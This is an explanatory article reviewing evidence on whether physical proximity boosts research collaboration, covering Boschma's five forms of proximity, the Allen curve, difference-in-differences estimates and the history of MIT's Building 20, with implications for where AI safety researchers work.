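# Physical proximity and research collaboration: the evidence, and what it implies for where AI safety researchers work

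## What the research on proximity measures

Economists, sociologists and management scholars have studied for decades whether researchers who work close together talk more, start more joint projects and do better work than those who work apart. The answer matters to funders of research, especially in fields with limited money, such as AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Funders can gather researchers in a few places, which means asking some of them to move, or leave them where they are and pay for travel.

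Here, co-location means working in the same building or within a short walk of each other for months or years. Temporary co-location means being in the same place for hours, days or weeks. Conferences are the familiar example, and Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, also include site visits, staff rotations and trade shows. A permanent office may require a family to change cities, while a retreat takes a week. According to *On the role played by temporary geographical proximity in knowledge transmission*, short or medium-length visits are often enough for the exchange that partners need to cooperate. If that holds widely, a hub (a place where many researchers in one field, from different organisations, work close together) has to offer something that visits cannot.

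### Five kinds of closeness

Two researchers who share a corridor usually also share a department and attend the same seminars, and they may have friends in common. Any of these could explain a joint paper. To try to separate these influences, the economic geographer Ron Boschma distinguished five forms of proximity in *Proximity and Innovation* (2005). He argued that too little or too much of any of them can do harm.

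| Form | What makes two parties close | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Shared knowledge and expertise | Misunderstanding | Few sources of new ideas |
| Organisational | Common control, within one organisation or a network | Opportunism | Bureaucracy |
| Social | Trust from friendship, kinship or past experience | Opportunism | Loyalty that clouds judgement |
| Institutional | Shared laws, norms and habits | Opportunism | Rigidity |
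| Geographical | Short physical distance | Nothing learned from neighbours | Too few links to the outside |

Boschma argues that physical proximity is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to learn from each other. Old friends can work together across an ocean, and so can members of a project with a clear division of tasks. If something needs explaining in person, one of them can travel. People also learn very little from a neighbour whose work they cannot follow. Boschma does allow that, in theory, proximity combined with some shared knowledge is enough. His argument is conceptual and concerns firms and regions rather than laboratories, so it is more useful for organising the evidence than as evidence itself.

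In *Does geographical proximity favour innovation?*, Boschma (2005) criticised studies that find more patents in regions with more universities or research spending and conclude that knowledge passes between neighbours. Regional totals don't show who learned from whom. The useful contacts may have been hundreds of miles away, and belonging to a particular network may have mattered more than living nearby. The same doubt applies to a single building. Two occupants may write a paper together because they share the building, or because they once had the same supervisor.

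The forms of proximity also reinforce one another. Frequent meetings build trust, and people who trust each other may arrange to work nearby. Balland and Boschma's *Proximity and Innovation: From Statics to Dynamics* later extended the framework to describe how past ties can increase all five forms, including physical proximity. Collaboration can therefore cause proximity as well as result from it, which makes a simple correlation between the two hard to interpret.

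### How distance could matter

If proximity has an effect of its own, it may work by lowering search costs, which are the time and effort it takes to find a suitable collaborator and learn what that person works on. These costs are higher than one might expect in an age of online profiles. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues) lists what a scientist would want to know about a possible partner, including whether their skills complement each other, what the other person currently cares about, what funding and equipment that person has access to, whether their schedules fit, and whether they get on. Most of this doesn't appear in a publication list, but a scientist may learn some of it from a chat by the coffee machine.

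Execution costs are the time and effort spent meeting, coordinating and explaining once a joint project has begun. Researchers who work near each other can settle in two minutes a misunderstanding that would otherwise need a scheduled call, and each can see whether the other is making progress.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, worked out how to distinguish search costs from execution costs. Moving two laboratories into the same building lowers both, so either could explain an increase in joint work after the move. Moving laboratories apart is more informative, because groups that already know each other's work still know it after they separate. Their collaboration should therefore continue if search costs were the main obstacle, but fall if execution costs were, since separation raises execution costs again almost at once.

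Working in the same place makes collaboration easier, which can also affect the quality of the work. Researchers take on weaker ideas that they would not have pursued at a distance, but they may also put more effort into their good ideas. Catalini therefore expects co-location to produce more papers at both the low and high ends of the quality scale, which could leave the average unchanged.

Researchers can also benefit from colleagues without working on a project with them. These benefits, called spillovers, include warnings that a method does not work, pointers to papers, and the example of someone who does the job well. Some spillovers need hardly any contact. Boschma describes firms in a cluster that notice a rival's successful experiment and copy it at almost no cost, without any agreement or joint work.

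These mechanisms give a funder reasons to support different things. If the main obstacle is finding collaborators, it may be enough to bring people together for a season. If joint work is much harder at a distance, that is a reason to keep a project's members in one place until the project ends. If spillovers are large and depend on daily contact, they would favour a lasting hub, even for people who never write a paper together.

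### What the studies count

Conversations are the outcome closest to the mechanism. Researchers can ask people whom they talk to, which relies on memory, or record contact directly. *Engineering serendipity* used electronic badges to record face-to-face encounters between scientists at a symposium, then tracked their publications for six years. The long follow-up was necessary because a record of who spoke to whom does not show whether anything useful came of it.

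Joint papers are the most common measure of collaboration because publication databases list every author and usually an address. Katz and Martin, in *What is Research Collaboration?*, call coauthorship "no more than a partial indicator" of it. Someone who finds the flaw in a proof may get only a line in the acknowledgements, or nothing. Katz and Martin also point out that collaboration between institutions need not involve collaboration between individuals. A paper by one scientist with posts at two universities can look like the work of both. Databases also omit unpublished work. Catalini notes that abandoned projects don't appear in them, so his data are more informative about the best results of proximity than about the worst.

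Grant applications appear much sooner than papers. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, the deadline was only weeks after the researchers met. A joint application shows that two people were willing to work together, but not that they did. This scheme also required at least two investigators on every application, so all applicants had to find a partner, and the count of joint applications mainly shows whom they picked.

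Citations are an imperfect proxy for quality because they measure attention. Citation habits differ between fields, older papers have had longer to collect citations, and most papers collect few while a handful collect so many that one can skew an average. Catalini partly corrects for these problems by ranking papers against others from the same year and the relevant fields. *Proximity*, Clancy's review of work on innovation and distance, explains that people are more likely to cite authors they know, and more likely to know authors who live nearby. In research on proximity, extra citations from neighbours may therefore reflect acquaintance as much as merit. Clancy also warns against relying heavily on citations between patents.

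Novelty is even harder to measure. One common score, the disruption index, depends on whether later work cites a paper without also citing that paper's own references. Another approach measures how alike two groups have become. Catalini compares the keywords and the references that two laboratories use. A pair that shares no keywords scores 0, and the score rises towards 1 as their lists come to match. He excludes papers the two laboratories wrote together, since these would automatically make them look alike. Neither method can distinguish a fruitful new idea from a merely unusual one. None of these measures, from counts of conversations to disruption scores, establishes whether a piece of AI safety research made an AI system safer.

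Most of these studies use pairs of researchers as their unit of analysis. A gathering of 400 people contains 79,800 possible pairs, and nearly all of them will never work together. Because the baseline rate is so low, a large relative increase in collaboration can be small in absolute terms. If the chance of collaboration doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, that adds one collaboration for every thousand pairs. Whether this is worth paying for depends on the cost of the meeting and the quality of the extra project.

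### Selection, and how to get around it

People who already want to work together choose to sit together, and this selection effect makes proximity look more powerful than it is. For example, if a university puts its two robotics groups on one floor because they are planning a joint centre, it will later find that groups on the same floor write more papers together. Studies of conferences have the same problem. Chai and Freeman observe that committees may favour productive applicants and that scientists decide for themselves whether to apply, so attendees might have found new partners anyway.

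As a partial remedy, Chai and Freeman matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had not attended but worked on similar topics and had similar experience, output and citations. Matching can account only for characteristics in the data, so the two groups may still differ in ambition or in whether they were already looking for a collaborator.

In a randomised trial, researchers don't choose who they are near. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 researchers to rooms at a symposium, where they spent 90 minutes presenting and discussing ideas, and compared pairs who had been in the same room with pairs who had not. Because the assignment was random, eagerness to collaborate should be equally common in both sets of pairs, apart from chance differences. The weakness of such trials is that scientists will accept random assignment for an evening far more readily than for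 where they work over the next five years.

To study long-term co-location, researchers therefore look for forced moves, in which something unrelated to research decides who sits next to whom. The leading example is the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris, which Catalini studied. Forced moves are not fully random, because administrators still have some discretion and theoretical groups are easier to move than groups with heavy equipment. The upheaval may also change how people work. Researchers usually combine a forced move with a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of proximity from these other influences.

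### Difference-in-differences: a small example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a university relocates its laboratories during building repairs. The move brings 200 pairs of laboratories into the same building for the first time, while another 1,000 pairs remain in separate buildings throughout. The table gives the share of pairs that wrote at least one joint paper in the three years before the move and the three years after.

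| Invented data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs brought together | 4% (8 pairs) | 9% (18 pairs) | +5 points |
| 1,000 pairs kept apart | 3% (30 pairs) | 5% (50 pairs) | +2 points |

Comparing the two groups after the move gives a gap of 4 percentage points, but 1 of those points existed before anybody moved. Comparing the relocated pairs with their own past gives 5 points, but the other pairs rose by 2 points over the same years, perhaps because of a new grant scheme. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines the estimate through the average outcome of each group in each period. With T for the average in the treated group (here, the pairs brought together) and C for the average in the comparison group, it is

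$$\tau = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

which comes to (9 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 3 points. Among 200 pairs, that is 6 additional collaborating pairs.

This estimate depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which here means that without the move, the relocated pairs would have risen from 4% to 6%, the same increase as the other pairs. Nobody can observe that 6%. If the administrators had favoured laboratories with joint plans, the relocated pairs might have reached 8% even without moving, and the true effect would be 1 percentage point. Researchers therefore look at earlier years. If the two groups had been rising at the same rate for a long time before the move, the assumption is easier to believe, although their trends could still have diverged afterwards.

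*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) also requires that there is no anticipation. Laboratories that know a year ahead who their new neighbours will be might start talking early, which would raise the "before" figure and shrink the estimate. The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The comparison group rose by 2 points, which was an increase of two thirds. If the relocated pairs would also have risen by 2 points without the move, from 4% to 6%, the effect of the move is a factor of 1.5. If they would have risen by two thirds, to about 6.7%, the factor is 1.35.

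Finally, the estimate applies to the pairs that the repairs brought together. Researchers who join a hub usually choose it because they want to work with people there. Proximity could help them more than it helped those pairs, because they have more to discuss, or less, because many of them would have worked together anyway.

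## How communication falls with distance: the Allen curve

Thomas Allen, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, measured how often engineers talked to each other. He found that the probability of two colleagues regularly discussing technical matters falls steeply as the walk between their desks gets longer. Researchers now call this relationship the Allen curve.

Allen cared about these conversations because they were associated with good work. *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity* (Allen, 1986) lists several studies that linked the two. In one, engineers in different organisations worked on identical problems, and the better performers got a larger share of their ideas from colleagues in their own organisation. This association explains why managers of industrial laboratories took an interest in where people sat, but it doesn't prove that talking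 improved the work, because able engineers may simply attract more conversation.

### How Allen measured it

Allen measured the walking distance between desks, along corridors and around walls, rather than the straight line. For each engineer, he grouped colleagues by distance into three-metre bands. He then calculated the share of people in each band that the engineer discussed technical matters with at least once a week, and pooled the results from seven laboratories.

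Allen had to divide by the number of people in each distance band because most engineers have many more colleagues far away than nearby. In the invented example below, ten engineers report whom they talk to, and each pair consists of one of these engineers and one colleague. The table shows four of the bands.

| Walking distance | Pairs in the band | Pairs that talk at least weekly | Probability |
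|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 m | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 12–15 m | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 48–51 m | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| 90–93 m | 250 | 10 | 4% |

These engineers are five times as likely to talk weekly with someone 3 to 6 metres away as with someone 50 metres away. The raw counts don't show this difference, and the furthest band even has the most conversations. Pooling many engineers also makes the percentages less erratic, because an engineer with only four colleagues in a band can only talk weekly with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them.

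Allen's curve drops quickly and reaches a low plateau within about 50 metres, although it is sometimes cited as levelling off at 25 to 30 metres. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Effects of Physical Location on Communication Patterns (Continued)* (2007) plot the curve on a vertical axis that stops at 0.25, so even among the nearest colleagues, the chance of a weekly technical conversation was no more than about one in four. The curve describes horizontal distance. Separation by floor is "disastrous" for communication, according to the same slides.

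A 50-metre walk takes well under a minute, but the walk is only one of the things that discourage people from asking for help, which may partly explain why such a short distance matters so much. Allen also counted tedium and any loss of self-esteem, according to a summary of his book on the Rockefeller Archive Center's blog. He found that successful projects had more communication with colleagues outside the project team, but that engineers rarely consulted those colleagues. One way engineers reduced the risk of embarrassment was to ask only people they already knew socially. Someone who passes a colleague's desk every day has more chances to get to know them.

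Allen's 1977 book, *Managing the Flow of Technology*, drew on earlier research, although popular accounts often date his discovery of the curve to the late 1970s. *A Field Experiment to Improve Communications in a Product Engineering Department* (Allen and Gerstberger, 1973) reported a year-long study of how a new office layout affected communication. Allen and Fusfeld's working paper, *Research laboratory architecture and the structuring of communications*, followed in 1974. The Rockefeller Archive Center's summary dates the studies behind the book to the 1960s and 1970s and places them in the aerospace industry.

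Allen's original evidence predates office email and concerns engineers. He distinguished them from scientists, who in his view shared more of their knowledge through published literature. Researchers who publish most of what they learn may depend less on nearby colleagues than his engineers did.

### Does the seating plan explain the curve?

Companies tend to give each department its own part of the building, and people in the same department have more to discuss with each other. The curve could therefore appear even if distance had no effect. The 2007 slides address this objection under the heading "An Artifact of Organization?" by recalculating the curve with controls for organisational affiliation.

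Slides from another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture plot how likely two people are to talk at distances of up to 60 metres, with separate curves for pairs in the same department and pairs in different departments. Colleagues in the same department are more likely to talk at any given distance, but both curves fall as the distance grows. Sharing a project also makes a pair more likely to talk, but the likelihood still falls with distance.

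In the slides, the boost to communication from sharing a department depends on 1/N, where N is the number of people in the department. This makes sense, because an engineer can keep up weekly conversations with five colleagues more easily than with fifty. The boost from sharing a project depends on how closely the parts of the project are connected. A strong enough connection can outweigh distance, so two engineers whose components must fit together may talk more from opposite ends of a floor than two neighbours on unrelated projects do.

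Controls for department and project can't rule out selection within a department, where friends or people who share a narrow speciality may ask for adjacent desks. Surveys also depend on memory, and people may remember a chat with a neighbour more easily than a call to someone in another wing. The pairs aren't independent either. One very talkative engineer raises the figures for every pair they belong to, so a thousand pairs contain less information than a thousand independent observations would.

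*The effects of R&D team co-location on communication patterns* (Van den Bulte and Moenaert, 1998) provides a better test. It used data on who communicated with whom as an industrial company regrouped its research and development (R&D) teams in a new facility, and a network analysis method that deals with the dependence between pairs. Communication among the R&D teams increased after the move. Long-standing friendships and shared specialities can't easily explain the increase, because the study followed the same company over time.

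The move also took the R&D teams further from the marketing department, yet those two groups communicated as often as before. Van den Bulte and Moenaert suggest that business procedures that came with the relocation kept the contact going, or that the effect of distance depends on what people need to discuss and which medium they use. The move also wasn't random. The company presumably regrouped its R&D teams so that they would work together more closely, and it may have encouraged this in other ways at the same time.

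### A plateau or an inverse-square law?

Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, later claimed that the probability of regular communication declines as the inverse square of distance. For a distance *d*, this means

$$p = \frac{k}{d^2}$$

where *k* is a constant. Suppose that two engineers with desks 5 metres apart have a 20% chance of talking every week. With *d* in metres, *k* is then 0.2 × 25 = 5, and the formula gives 5% at 10 metres, 0.2% at 50 metres and 0.05% at 100 metres.

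These figures don't fit a plateau. If the curve levels off at 4%, as in the invented table above, the true probability is 20 times the predicted one at 50 metres and 80 times at 100 metres. The formula also fails below about 2.2 metres, where it gives a probability greater than 1. At best, an inverse-square law describes the steep part of the curve. Adding a constant, p = a + k/d², would allow for a background level of contact, *a*, that doesn't depend on distance. Popular accounts that call the decline exponential have a similar problem, since a simple exponential curve also falls towards zero.

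If the inverse-square law held at all distances, moving two groups from 100 metres apart to 50 would make their members four times as likely to talk. On a plateau, the same move would achieve almost nothing, and the groups would have to be much closer together before it helped. Allen's pooled data fit the plateau better, so an organisation that rents space at the far end of a large building shouldn't expect much benefit from being in the same building.

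Allen and colleagues caution that even at very short distances, people are unlikely to communicate regularly about technical matters unless they have a reason to. Being in the same department or project team can give them a reason and make such communication much more likely. A landlord who rents neighbouring desks to groups with unrelated work should therefore expect little technical conversation between them.

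### Three kinds of technical communication

In his 1986 paper, Allen also distinguished two reasons engineers talk. The first is to coordinate, with one engineer passing on results that another's work depends on. The second is to keep up to date with a technical speciality. An engineer may not need this for the job at hand, but over the years it can markedly affect the quality of their work.

If a company seats everyone on a project together, they can coordinate easily, but they lose touch with others in their speciality. Seating people by speciality keeps them current but makes the project harder to manage. Allen argued that the choice should depend on how fast the field changes, how long an engineer will spend on the project and how much its parts depend on each other. Long assignments in fast-moving fields favour seating by speciality, while closely connected tasks favour seating by project.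 He complained that companies usually left engineers in their home departments for short projects and moved them out for long ones, the reverse of what he recommended.

Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare plot a similar trade-off for a laboratory labelled H, where managers could move between 10% and 50% of staff to another building to mix the departments. Mixing increases communication between departments but reduces communication within them. A shared workspace faces the same problem, because a desk close to one group is further from another.

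Allen later added a third type, communication for inspiration, which produces creative ideas. *The architecture of innovation* (2014), a study of face-to-face contact in an organisation with two buildings, quotes his view that this type is "absolutely critical" where an organisation relies on creative solutions. The study points out that most managers already know about the other two types and provide offices and meeting rooms for them. Creative conversations often involve people from different projects or specialities, who have no reason to book a room together.

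Allen thought the third type, creative conversation, was the most sensitive to distance because nobody crosses a building for an idea they don't know a colleague has. Engineers who need each other's results will make the walk, because otherwise their work stops, and an engineer who wants to keep up with a speciality usually knows whom to ask. Coordination depends largely on the effort of working together, whereas near-strangers must first discover that they have something to discuss.

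The 2007 slides apply the argument to seat planning. Managers rate each pair of engineers as high or low on the interdependence of their work and on their potential for creativity. According to a note in the slides, if certain people aren't near each other, they won't communicate and the potential for creativity will be lost. This warning makes most sense for pairs with high creative potential and little interdependence, since nothing else would bring them together.

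The argument is plausible, but the curve can't confirm it. Allen's measure counts all weekly technical conversations together, so it doesn't show whether creative ones decline faster with distance than the rest. It also leaves out conversations between people who talk only once every few months, which may include some of the most useful chance meetings.

### Telephone and email

Allen found that engineers who sat farther apart telephoned each other less, as well as talking less face to face, so they were not making up for the distance with calls. The data included a computer manufacturer with widely scattered sites.

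The 2007 slides plot the probability that people communicate by telephone against the probability that they communicate face to face. They report that the use of email, telephone and video is strongly correlated with face-to-face contact. They attribute this partly to the fact that complex problems are hard to discuss by telephone or email, so an engineer may call only to arrange a visit and then discuss the problem in person.

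Shared projects could explain some of the correlation more simply. Two people on the same project have more to discuss, so they probably meet, call and write more often, even if none of these leads to the others. The correlation is good evidence that the telephone didn't cancel the effect of distance, but weaker evidence that meeting in person causes people to call.

In 1986, Allen tried to predict how computers would change this. He expected information systems to help most with coordination, because they could easily carry progress reports and design changes. He doubted they would help engineers as much with keeping up with their specialities. The systems could retrieve only what somebody had written down, and engineers made little use of written sources, which they had to translate into a form relevant to their own problem. Language models can now do some of that translation, which weakens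 this part of his argument, but they still can't retrieve what a colleague has never written down.

### What digital records show

Email leaves a record, so researchers can study it without relying on people's memory. *Sensing Informal Networks in Organizations* found that employees at one company were less likely to email each other if they sat far apart. This agrees with Allen's finding that communication through other media falls with distance, as conversation does.

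*Spatial structure of workplace and communication between colleagues*, a larger study at MIT by Sevtsuk, Chancey and colleagues, used anonymised email records from February 2020, the month before the pandemic changed campus routines. The data covered 33 departments, laboratories and research groups with 1,455 office occupants, according to MIT News' *Building bridges, not silos*. The records counted emails between units, so the researchers used the number of people in each unit to estimate the typical exchange between individuals. They also used a commuting survey to model people's likely routes to their offices and estimate who would walk past whose door.

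People were more likely to exchange email if their offices were a shorter walk apart, if they had access to the same places to eat, or if they could reach each other without going outdoors. Indoor routes may matter less in places with milder winters than Massachusetts. Crowded corridors were associated with less email and crowded cafeterias with more, perhaps because people sit down together at lunch but only nod to each other in a busy corridor.

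Across the whole campus, people who were more likely to pass each other's offices were also more likely to exchange email. But the relationship could reverse after controlling for unobserved relationships within departments and research units, which complicates the claim that email follows face-to-face contact. Sevtsuk and colleagues suggest that colleagues who often run into each other may talk instead of writing. If so, passing in a corridor can lead strangers to start emailing and close colleagues to email less. Email records can't settle this because they don't show who spoke to whom. The study also looks only at where people happened to work at one time, so its results may partly reflect decisions about who sits near whom.

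*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) deals with that worry much better. It studied software engineers at a large online retailer whose headquarters had two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Before the pandemic, 49% of the headquarters engineers were on teams with everyone in one building, and 34% were on teams split between the two. The other 17% had teammates who worked remotely or at other sites. The office closures in 2020 separated all of them, so if proximity mattered, the single-building teams should have lost the most.

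At this company, colleagues must review an engineer's code before it goes live, and they leave written comments on it. The study covers 174,014 comments on the work of 1,055 engineers between August 2019 and December 2020. While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams received 23.9% more comments than those on teams split between the two buildings, a difference of 1.92 comments per piece of code. After the offices closed, the gap narrowed by 1.47 comments. The study's estimate that proximity increased comments by 18.3% is based on this narrowing.

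About 0.45 comments of the original gap remained when nobody was in the office, so current proximity can't explain that part. It may reflect long-standing differences between the teams, or habits they had formed while sitting together. On these figures, a simple comparison of teams before the pandemic would have overstated the effect of proximity by roughly 30%.

This difference-in-differences estimate could mislead if the pandemic disrupted single-building teams more for some other reason. But a general disruption to these engineers' work would probably have reduced comments from all colleagues, and only teammates' comments fell. The lost comments were disproportionately ones that a machine-learning classifier rated as likely to be helpful.

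The comments were digital even when the commenter sat a few desks away, so this is a direct test of whether online contact replaces conversation. At this company it didn't. Engineers who sat near their teammates asked more follow-up questions online and sought feedback from a wider range of people. Being nearby increased feedback most for new and young engineers, who also lost the most feedback when they had to work apart. When MIT closed its campus, its researchers also formed fewer new weak ties, meaning contacts they rarely talked to and shared few other contacts with.

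Working in separate headquarters buildings, a ten-minute walk apart, reduced feedback between teammates as much as working several states apart. This fits a plateau far better than an inverse-square law, under which a few hundred metres and a thousand kilometres would have very different effects. One possible reason is that the daily team meeting lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Few people thought it worth walking ten minutes each way, and if one person joined by video, usually everyone did.

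The modern evidence therefore supports Allen's claim that people communicate less when they work further apart, even with email and video calls. It doesn't confirm his figure of 50 metres, because Emanuel and colleagues compared buildings and cities, not three-metre bands. A study of code reviews also can't show how distance affects a conversation about a new research idea.

Their data also show that when a team in one building hired someone who worked elsewhere, feedback between the original teammates dropped sharply, although they still sat together. Hiring another person in the same building had no such effect. Allen's curve doesn't capture this drop because it treats each pair of people separately. The researchers suspect that moving meetings online for the distant colleague weakened the ties among everyone else. If they are right, an office full of people who spend the day on calls with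 colleagues elsewhere may lose much of the benefit of sharing a building.

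## MIT's Building 20 and the effect of office layout

Building 20 was a three-storey wooden building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that housed researchers from 1943 to 1998. Several important projects began there. Writers on innovation often say the building made people more creative by bringing them together, but former occupants disagree about why the projects began there, and chance meetings are only one of the reasons they give.

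### From radar laboratory to spare space

Building 20's first occupant was the Radiation Laboratory, a secret wartime project to develop radar. *Building 20*, Garfinkel's 1991 history, describes how the laboratory recruited its first scientists in closed-door interviews during a physics conference at MIT in 1940. It started in another building and soon ran out of room. In 1942, an official telephoned an architect and asked for preliminary plans for a 200,000-square-foot building by the end of the day. The city's building codes prohibited wooden buildings in the area, so MIT got a permit only by promising to tear this one down once nobody needed it. The contractor expected it to last for the war "and six months thereafter", according to MIT News' *Building 20 denizens say farewell to former home*.

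After the war, MIT used the building for its new Research Laboratory of Electronics (RLE), which combined electronics, physics, nuclear science and acoustics. RLE began moving to permanent quarters in 1957, and various other groups took its place. *Building 20* (Zwicky, 2012), a linguist's recollection of working there, lists a piano repair shop, a cell-culture laboratory, an ice research laboratory and the Tech Model Railroad Club among the tenants over the years.

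Building 20's roof leaked, its windows never fitted properly, and its rooms were cold in winter and stifling in summer. In the 1970s the city began pressing MIT to tear the building down, but MIT was reluctant to lose so much usable space and did not demolish it until 1998. The Stata Center, designed by the architect Frank Gehry, opened on the site in 2004.

### Three projects and their links to the building

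In 1952, the physicist Jerrold Zacharias knocked out two floors of Building 20 to make room for a three-storey metal column, part of an atomic clock. Garfinkel calls the clock the world's first, but the US National Bureau of Standards had announced one in 1949. The temporary building clearly helped Zacharias, since few universities would let a professor remove two floors from a permanent one. But nothing in Garfinkel's account suggests that he got the idea from a neighbour.

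Amar Bose's loudspeakers are more loosely connected to Building 20. In 1956, while finishing a doctorate on communications theory, Bose bought a hi-fi system that sounded terrible. He spent the summer in the building's Acoustics Laboratory trying to find out why, and later returned to work at night in its anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, one of RLE's first three directors, noticed a device with 22 loudspeakers in Bose's office and asked how it related to his official subject. It was unrelated, but Wiesner approved the project anyway, and five years later Bose founded a company. Wiesner came across the device by chance, but the encounter gave Bose permission to continue rather than an idea from another field.

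The third example is linguistics. Noam Chomsky, then new to MIT, shared an office with Louis Smullin, who studied microwave tubes, because RLE hoped to build computers that could translate languages. Garfinkel reports no effect on the work of either man, although popular accounts celebrate such pairings. Morris Halle, who set up the linguistics programme, credited the amount of space. Linguistics students elsewhere spent most of their time alone in the library, but Building 20 had enough room for group discussion and work. Halle told the farewell gathering in 1998 that MIT would not have developed linguistics, a risky project at the time, without the building.

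### Five explanations for the building's success

Several speakers at the farewell credited the mixture of disciplines. Walter Morrow, an electrical engineer, recalled that the laboratories were so cramped that people pinned their doors open with equipment, which let anyone in the corridor see what they were doing. In MIT News' *Former occupants recall Building 20 goings-on*, Don Bruck remembers noises like gunfire from the floor below, where Harold Edgerton's group was photographing bullets passing through apples. Bruck's colleagues replied by dropping a desk on the floor. They plainly knew about Edgerton's work, but Bruck mentions no collaboration.

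Other occupants, in a 1979 survey that Garfinkel describes, called the building intellectually stimulating but complained of isolation. According to IT World Canada, Gehry said that its small, closed offices encouraged researchers to work alone, though he had a reason to say so because he designed its replacement. The building was also too large for everyone to be close together. Its 200,000 square feet on three storeys come to about 6,200 square metres per floor. A circular floor of that size would be 89 metres across, and Building 20, a long block with several wings, was more spread out. Many people on the same floor must have worked more than 50 metres apart, where the Allen curve has already levelled off.

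A second explanation is that occupants could alter the building, which was the feature they valued most in the 1979 survey. Walter Rosenblith, who studied hearing and vision, took out the doors and walls of one laboratory and made a floating room, free from vibration. This freedom matters most to people with large or delicate apparatus and would do little for a theorist. The freedom had largely disappeared by 1991 because the walls contained asbestos. When a workman drilled through one by mistake, everyone had to stay out of the area for five days. Comparing the number of new projects before and after the asbestos precautions began would roughly test this explanation, but none of these histories provides those counts.

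Halle preferred a third explanation. He scoffed at attempts to romanticise the building and said the most important fact was that it was "undervalued space". Stewart Brand generalised a similar idea in *How Buildings Learn*, where he described "Low Road" buildings as low-rent, with no style and a high turnover of occupants (quoted in mammoth's *low roads and architecture*, 2011). In a longer discussion reproduced by City of Sound (2004), Brand argues that temporary projects flourish in such buildings because supervision is light and nobody thinks the space is worth fighting over. Edgerton, for example, could offer room to a first-year student who wanted to build solar cars. Low status also had drawbacks, and one professor complained in the survey of being "put in storage".

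Money is the fourth explanation. By Garfinkel's account, the military put more than $2 billion into the Radiation Laboratory and later gave RLE $600,000 a year with very few conditions. When RLE wanted to study the biology of the brain, Wiesner asked the Navy's contract officer whether that was allowed. The officer asked whether it involved electrons. It did, so he approved the work.

The fifth is the quality of the staff. More than 4,000 people worked for the Radiation Laboratory by the end of the war, and RLE kept some of the best electronics researchers in the world. Garfinkel gives those researchers most of the credit for RLE's success, although he thinks the building helped. The Radiation Laboratory started recruiting three years before Building 20 existed, so the building can't be the reason the laboratory's first scientists were so good.

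### Why one building can't settle the question

RLE had all five advantages at once during its years in Building 20. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare buildings that had only some of them, such as a comfortable permanent laboratory with equally good staff and funding. MIT's other temporary wartime buildings would also be useful comparisons. If they were just as cheap but their occupants achieved less, low rent alone could not explain the difference. However, most of them burned down or were demolished long ago, and nobody held a farewell event to record the work done in them.

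Writers also chose Building 20 because of its successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an MIT research group has a 2% chance of doing something famous in any decade, wherever it works. A building with 40 groups would then produce about four famous pieces of work over 50 years. A list of successes can't show whether Building 20 did better than that, because it leaves out the groups that achieved little and those that worked elsewhere.

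The recollections are selective as well. The 250 people who came to the farewell were probably fonder of the building than those who stayed away. Alumni who answered questions for an exhibition in 1978 praised its windows and its disposable walls, but the survey of occupants a year later also recorded complaints.

Brand did make one comparison, telling the Los Angeles Times (1994) that MIT's $44 million Media Lab building got in the way of the people who worked there, while creative people loved Building 20. But this compares how popular the buildings were, and their occupants differed in much more than their surroundings.

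Jonah Lehrer's popular 2012 *New Yorker* article, *Groupthink*, used Building 20 to argue that creativity comes from people with different perspectives meeting unpredictably. Zwicky quotes its passage on linguistics, in which Halle receives the least valuable space on campus, tears down several room dividers and turns a solitary field into a group activity. Halle's remarks to Garfinkel two decades earlier support the main points of that story but not Lehrer's broader argument, because they describe linguists who benefited from having room to talk to other linguists. Zwicky believes the building's low, horizontal layout encouraged chance meetings. He regularly walked past the office of the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin and sometimes stopped to chat, though he doesn't claim these chats changed anyone's research.

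### Contact between floors

Measurements of who talks to whom under different layouts are more informative. Allen compared how likely people on different floors were to communicate at least once a week. The probability was 0.04 in one ordinary building and 0.01 in another. It was 0.14 in the Decker Building at Corning, a glass manufacturer, where an atrium connects the floors. At Steelcase, an office-furniture company, the probability rose from 0.026 to 0.048 after a move.

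If two floors have 50 people each, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs with one person on each floor.

| Building | Probability of weekly communication | Expected pairs out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building A | 0.04 | 100 |
| Ordinary building B | 0.01 | 25 |
| Decker Building | 0.14 | 350 |
| Steelcase before the move | 0.026 | 65 |
| Steelcase after the move | 0.048 | 120 |

The Decker figure is 3.5 times that of one ordinary building and 14 times that of the other, so the apparent benefit of its design depends on which building it is compared with. The companies did different work and may have divided their departments between floors differently. The probability also depends on how many people work on each floor. If an engineer talks every week to three people upstairs, the probability is 0.06 when 50 people work there and 0.03 when 100 do.

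The Steelcase comparison avoids some of these problems because it follows one company. But it has no control group, so the increase could partly reflect new projects, a reorganisation or the novelty of the workplace. Even if the move caused the whole increase, more than 95% of pairs on different floors still didn't talk every week.

### Shared routes

Layout also affects how often people meet, in ways that the distance between their desks doesn't capture. Two people with back-to-back offices may use different corridors and never meet, while two people 40 metres apart may pass each other several times a day on the way to the only lift. Kabo and colleagues (2014), in *Proximity Effects on the Dynamics and Outcomes of Scientific Collaborations*, therefore measured how much scientists' likely walking paths overlapped in two academic research buildings. Pairs with more overlap were more likely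 to start a new collaboration and to win funding for joint projects.

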